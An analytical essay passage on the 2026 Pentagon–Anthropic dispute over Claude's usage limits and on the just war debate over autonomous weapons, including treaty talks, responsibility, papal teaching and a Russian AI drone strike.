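Within a year of that podcast the Pentagon was in a much larger dispute with an AI company. According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon told officials in a memo to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms.

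Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that the government should have the final say over how it uses the technology, a source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a government. A commander also needs to know in advance that a system will work. Michael traced the quarrel to a discussion of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

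Anthropic replied that some uses were too dangerous to leave to the customer. Allowing "any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does, and legislators wrote much of the law on surveillance before AI could sift through millions of people's records. Anthropic was asking for less than the Google staff of 2018, who wanted a permanent ban on building any warfare technology.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it, or to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Amodei refused on 26 February. Hegseth made the declaration on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government normally uses the label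 for technology from hostile countries, and AEI says no American company had received it before.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic would sue. The company brought two cases under different laws, with opposite results so far.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026) and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else, but barred it from punishing the company more widely for refusing the Pentagon's terms and criticising it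 in public.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on 25 September in the narrower case, which concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The judges held, by two votes to one, that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

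Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

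### From whether to work with the military to on what terms

The industry's reaction was mixed. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Anthropic's employees supported Amodei, and The Philadelphia Inquirer suggested his stance might help the company recruit idealistic engineers. *AI vs. the Pentagon* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that workers at other technology companies began asking about their own employers' military contracts.

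People with no objection to defence work also protested. A group of national security, business and technology leaders from both parties wrote to Congress's armed services committees to oppose the threatened designation, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026) records.

Among the leading AI companies, the debate has largely shifted from whether to work with the military to what conditions a supplier may set. Anthropic was already on the Pentagon's classified networks when the dispute began. This shift is a success for Boyle's side of the argument. But some staff still object to military work, including the DeepMind employees who wanted all military contracts to end. Setting conditions also isn't new, since Google's 2018 principles allowed some military work and ruled out the rest.

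The consequences of refusing the Pentagon have become much more serious. Google lost one contract in 2018, whereas Anthropic faced a threat of compulsion and then a government blacklist. A company that now accepts the Pentagon's terms may have come to share Boyle's view of the national interest, or it may only fear the same treatment. Company policy was a fairly good guide to the industry's attitudes until 2026, but it is now less reliable.

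In the first days of the dispute, Boyle moderated a session called "AI in Defense of the West" at her firm's American Dynamism Summit. There, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, attacked Silicon Valley over the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that if AI companies took away white-collar jobs and also failed the military, the government would nationalise their technology. Moderating the session doesn't commit Boyle to Karp's opinions.

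At the 2024 Fortune conference, an audience member asked Boyle whether it was safe for Elon Musk to control Starlink, the SpaceX satellite network that Ukrainian forces depend on, when he could switch it off. Boyle, whose firm has invested in SpaceX, said she didn't worry about it, because the people there were patriotic and cared about the defence mission. Michael argued in 2026 that the military shouldn't have to trust a supplier in this way.

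Boyle's case for American Dynamism assumed that the United States, unlike China, couldn't force companies to help its armed forces. The Pentagon was considering doing so when it threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Her 2023 speech also named the loss of free speech as one way America could be beaten, and Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

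## The moral case for AI weapons, 2026

On 7 July 2026 The Washington Post published *The moral case for AI weapons*, an article by Boyle and Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens. They argue that the United States should build autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Both stand to gain if the Pentagon buys such weapons.

Boyle's earlier public arguments mostly didn't address the ethics of AI weapons. Her American Dynamism essay was about national renewal, and her warnings to the Pentagon were about procurement. An engineer could agree with all of these arguments and still refuse to work on a weapon that picks its own targets. Boyle had used just war theory to consider the ethics of weapons in her memo on Anduril, but she wrote that memo to support an investment. She and Stephens later used the theory to make the moral argument in public.

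### The conditions and the argument

Boyle and Stephens name four conditions of just war theory, which was developed by Christian thinkers including Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. Legitimate authority means that the war is started by a body with the right to do so, normally a government acting under its own laws. Right intention means fighting for a just aim, such as stopping an invasion, and not for revenge or territory. Last resort means that leaders have already tried the peaceful alternatives. Proportionality means that the harm must not outweigh the good. It applies to the war as a whole and to each attack, when a commander must weigh likely civilian deaths against the military gain.

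Authority, intention and last resort are tests for the leaders who decide on war, and have little to do with the choice of weapon. Proportionality matters much more to that choice, as does discrimination, which isn't among the four conditions. Discrimination forbids soldiers to target civilians, so they must be able to tell civilians and combatants apart.

The argument has four steps:

1. America's rivals will build autonomous weapons whatever the United States does.
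2. An American pause would therefore leave future wars to be fought on the rivals' terms.
3. Just war principles govern how people use arms, and don't forbid new kinds.
4. So the United States should build the best weapons first.

The conclusion also depends on the United States using such weapons more justly than its rivals would. Just war theory can't guarantee that, because it sets the same conditions for every country.

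### Whether a treaty could stop rivals

Ukrainian officials say that Russia has since May 2026 been testing drones that choose their own final targets, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), and Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea. Boyle and Stephens are right that the technology is spreading. It is harder to show that it would spread whatever the United States did, because the United States could work for a ban rather than just stop its own development.

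Charles Camosy, a Catholic theologian who opposes these weapons, thinks diplomacy has a better record than its critics allow. He gives landmines as his example in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He answers much the same arguments that Boyle and Stephens make, though he doesn't name them and isn't replying to them.

Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. The ban lost support among the countries that most feared an invasion, which is roughly what Boyle and Stephens would predict.

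A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to enforce than one on landmines. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software and a small computer. The Nvidia module that Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars.

The latest attempt to agree on a treaty failed on 21 November 2026 at a UN conference in Geneva. More than 100 countries had been pushing for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. But all 128 parties to the convention had to agree, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus,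 an instrument" without settling whether it would be binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

Russia's behaviour supports Boyle and Stephens, since a government that won't negotiate is unlikely to stop because America has. But the United States didn't push for a binding treaty either, and Løvold blames both countries for blocking legal rules on AI weapons. The talks therefore can't show how China, for example, would respond to an American government that wanted a ban.

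Supporters of a treaty could still follow the landmine campaigners of the 1990s, who gave up on consensus and wrote a ban with whichever countries were willing. Such a ban might make autonomous attacks on people disreputable, even for governments that didn't sign. But it would mainly restrain the armies most likely to obey it, the same problem Boyle and Stephens see in a pause.

### What a pause would cost

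Camosy concedes that countries which give up these weapons "may very well lose ground", if not to Russia and China then to armed groups as the technology gets cheaper. He argues that this does not settle the matter, because the bombings of Dresden and Hiroshima also served a military goal and were, in his view, wrong.

Christianity Today's *Just War Theory Is Supposed to Be Frustrating* (2026), an article on the war with Iran, argues that following just war principles might leave a country less secure, because they are meant to avoid evil even when it would be useful. Boyle and Stephens chose to argue from this tradition, so they can't treat the loss of a military advantage as decisive.

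They could reply that a government owes its citizens protection and that defeat by a more ruthless army might be worse for civilians on both sides. I find no weakness in that reply when the alternative really is defeat.

 
It is much weaker if a pause would only narrow America's lead.

The United States also has options between pausing and racing. Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic, who study the ethics and law of war, argue that just war duties begin before any fighting. A state should test an AI weapon rigorously and decide carefully which tasks to leave to people. It should also avoid developing the weapon in a way that starts a "security dilemma", in which one country arms to protect itself, its rivals feel threatened and arm faster, and everyone ends up less safe. If each country also skips tests to keep up, the weapons themselves become more dangerous.

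Testing takes time partly because AI weapons can fail in unfamiliar ways. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists decisions that people can't easily interpret, behaviour that shifts with new inputs, and performance that gets worse after deployment. A weapon might pass every test and still become unreliable a year later. Boyle and Stephens want the best weapons and want them first, but a country in a hurry may have to choose between the two.

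The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill in Congress, offers one compromise. It would require meaningful human control and, for five years, would make the military check AI-selected targets against a source that doesn't use AI. Camosy supports the bill. One objection is that checking takes time, and an enemy who doesn't check may shoot first. This objection is strong for defence against incoming missiles but weak for an attack on a building that will still be there in an hour.

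### Whether killing requires human judgement

Boyle and Stephens are right that just war theory doesn't rule out a weapon merely because it is new. But the theory can rule out a weapon that nobody could use while meeting the theory's conditions. Contagious disease is a standard example, because whoever releases it can't confine it to soldiers. Critics of autonomous weapons have to show that machines are unfit for the decisions these weapons make.

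Camosy says that judgements about proportionality and the protection of civilians "absolutely require a human being". He is sceptical of ASIMOV, a US government programme to develop numerical measures of how ethically difficult an autonomous weapon's task is and how ready the weapon is for it. His doubt is easiest to understand for proportionality, where a commander has to compare the lives of people in a house with the value of destroying the radio next door, with no agreed scale for measuring both.

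Telling civilians from combatants can be hard. The Patriot Post's *Can a Machine Fight a Just War?* (2026) gives the example of someone running towards a checkpoint, who might be attacking or fleeing. Soldiers sometimes get this wrong, but they can also notice fear or a raised hand at the last second, which a machine trained on past examples may miss.

Supporters reply that soldiers also kill civilians because they are frightened, tired or angry, and that a machine might make fewer mistakes. Palmer Luckey, another of Anduril's founders, asked in 2024 what was morally superior about a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. An autonomous weapon that recognised the bus would be an improvement on the mine, but it could still be worse than a soldier at telling targets apart.

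The reply works best where there are few civilians, as in a naval battle. A commander there can also make the moral judgement in advance, by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may fire. In a city, the situation can change between launch and impact, after the commander has stopped looking.

Andrew Walker, a Southern Baptist ethicist, objects to autonomous killing even if the machine is accurate. He argues in National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026) that an enemy is a morally responsible person, and that killing him justly means recognising him as one. Walker would let AI find targets and analyse intelligence, but he says a human must authorise the killing. Someone who thinks civilian lives matter most could answer that if the machine killed fewer innocent people, insisting on a human decision would let more of them die to preserve the moral seriousness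 of the person who fires.

Human approval doesn't guarantee much judgement either. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that the American military has used Maven to help generate more than 1,000 targets a day, and that it bombed more targets in 100 hours than the American-led coalition against Islamic State had in over six months. An officer who has to approve targets at that rate may do little more than sign off on them. In 2018 defenders of Maven hoped better software would make strikes more careful, but it has also let the military carry out many more of them.

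On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that targeting data still listed the school as part of a military compound, though the two had been separated years earlier. Officials blamed the old data, not the technology. A UN mission found that the strike was probably a war crime, because the United States hadn't done everything feasible to check the target. A fully autonomous weapon with the same data could have made the same mistake, so the strike is a clearer argument for better checking than for or against autonomous weapons.

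### Who would be responsible

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, it may be hard to say who is to blame. The commander didn't choose them as targets, the programmer wasn't there, and the manufacturer may have warned that the software was fallible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It is a problem for just war theory, which assumes that someone can answer for a wrongful death.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the problem is new. Artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles had already put distance between the people who use force and those who suffer it. On this view, AI speeds up the trend without fundamentally changing the moral rules. A commander who releases a weapon whose behavior he can't predict would be responsible for taking that risk, much as he would be for shelling a town he couldn't see.

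That is a good answer about blame in principle, but armies would still have to investigate and punish people in practice. The answer also spreads responsibility to the companies, since an engineer who knows how a weapon is likely to fail has helped cause the failure. The Google staff said much the same in 2018 when they refused to "outsource" moral responsibility for their technology. Boyle and Stephens can accept this and still think the weapons are worth building, but they can't leave all the responsibility with the military.

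Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, also thinks humans remain responsible, but her conclusion is more critical. She would rather ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future than how to make each weapon comply with the law.

### Whether wars would become easier to start

Sending robots to war instead of soldiers would save those soldiers' lives, which is a real moral benefit. A co-founder of Foundation, a company that makes robot soldiers, calls it "a moral imperative". But voters dislike seeing their soldiers killed, and this discourages governments from going to war. A president who expects no American deaths may be less patient with diplomacy, so using robots also makes it easier to ignore the principle that war should be a last resort.

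An essay from the Hoover Institution acknowledges the worry that cheap, precise weapons will make governments too confident of easy wars. It still opposes early bans, partly because Western countries have to defend themselves in an increasingly chaotic world. That is a reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The argument is also more persuasive for a country under attack than for one deciding whether to attack.

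The war with Iran shows why the conditions that Boyle and Stephens name matter. The Washington Stand reports that Christians asked whether the war was a last resort when Omani mediators said a diplomatic framework was still within reach, and whether a president acting without new approval from Congress had legitimate authority. Engineers cannot settle either question by building better weapons. If autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, people who accept these conditions have reason to want stronger political checks on going to war. They also have reason to care whether suppliers may set their own limits, as Anthropic tried to do.

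### The Pope's encyclical

Boyle argues as a Christian. Two months before her article, Pope Leo XIV had rejected much of this reasoning in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, or formal letter of church teaching. As Albert (2026) explains in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Leo called just war theory "now outdated" and wrote that people had too often used it to justify any kind of war. He still accepted a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". He also warned that AI would make conflict faster and more impersonal, lower the threshold for violence and reduce victims to data.

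His rule about weapons is stricter still: "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems." Even a drone that never hit a civilian would break this rule if the drone itself decided to kill.

Albert, a Catholic who teaches security studies, doesn't accept that just war theory is outdated. He thinks democracies should keep developing military AI, with much stronger guardrails, because they need it to protect the human dignity Leo defends. The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) argues that Leo's exception for self-defence still requires someone to decide when force is permissible. Any answer is likely to bring back conditions such as last resort and proportionality.

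Other respectable thinkers therefore join Boyle in keeping just war theory. In *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, a lecture at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Stimson (2026) also defends it as one of the structures that restrain violence. But keeping the theory doesn't by itself lead to Boyle's conclusion. Walker keeps it too, yet agrees with the Pope that a machine must never make the decision to kill.

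### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The day before The Washington Post published the article, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station, but it selected its final target itself. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching the tanks.

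The evidence that the drones were autonomous is strong, but it comes mainly from one side in the war. The New York Times reported the findings of Ukrainian officials and experts in August. Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator to control them, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. Investigators also read the terrain images and target categories stored on the drone's computer. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article didn't show the one that killed the three people.

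Boyle and Stephens could point out that Russia built this weapon without waiting for America, as their argument predicts. They could also blame the way Russia used it, since sending any drone at a petrol station in a city endangers civilians, and Russian pilots have killed many civilians with drones they controlled themselves. A better American weapon, under stricter orders, might have recognised the people and turned away.

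Camosy's argument leads to a different complaint, that no human was watching when people ran for shelter. A pilot might have called off the attack, although one willing to bomb a petrol station might not have. For Leo, the Russians did wrong as soon as they left the final choice to the drone, and would have done wrong even if it had hit an empty tank. Responsibility is fairly clear, because people chose the petrol station and trained the drone to attack what it found there. Moffett says treating all fuel containers as targets probably amounts to a war crime.

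The drone crashed because its navigation failed, which engineers can fix. But with better navigation, it would have reached the propane tanks, and the explosion might have killed more people.
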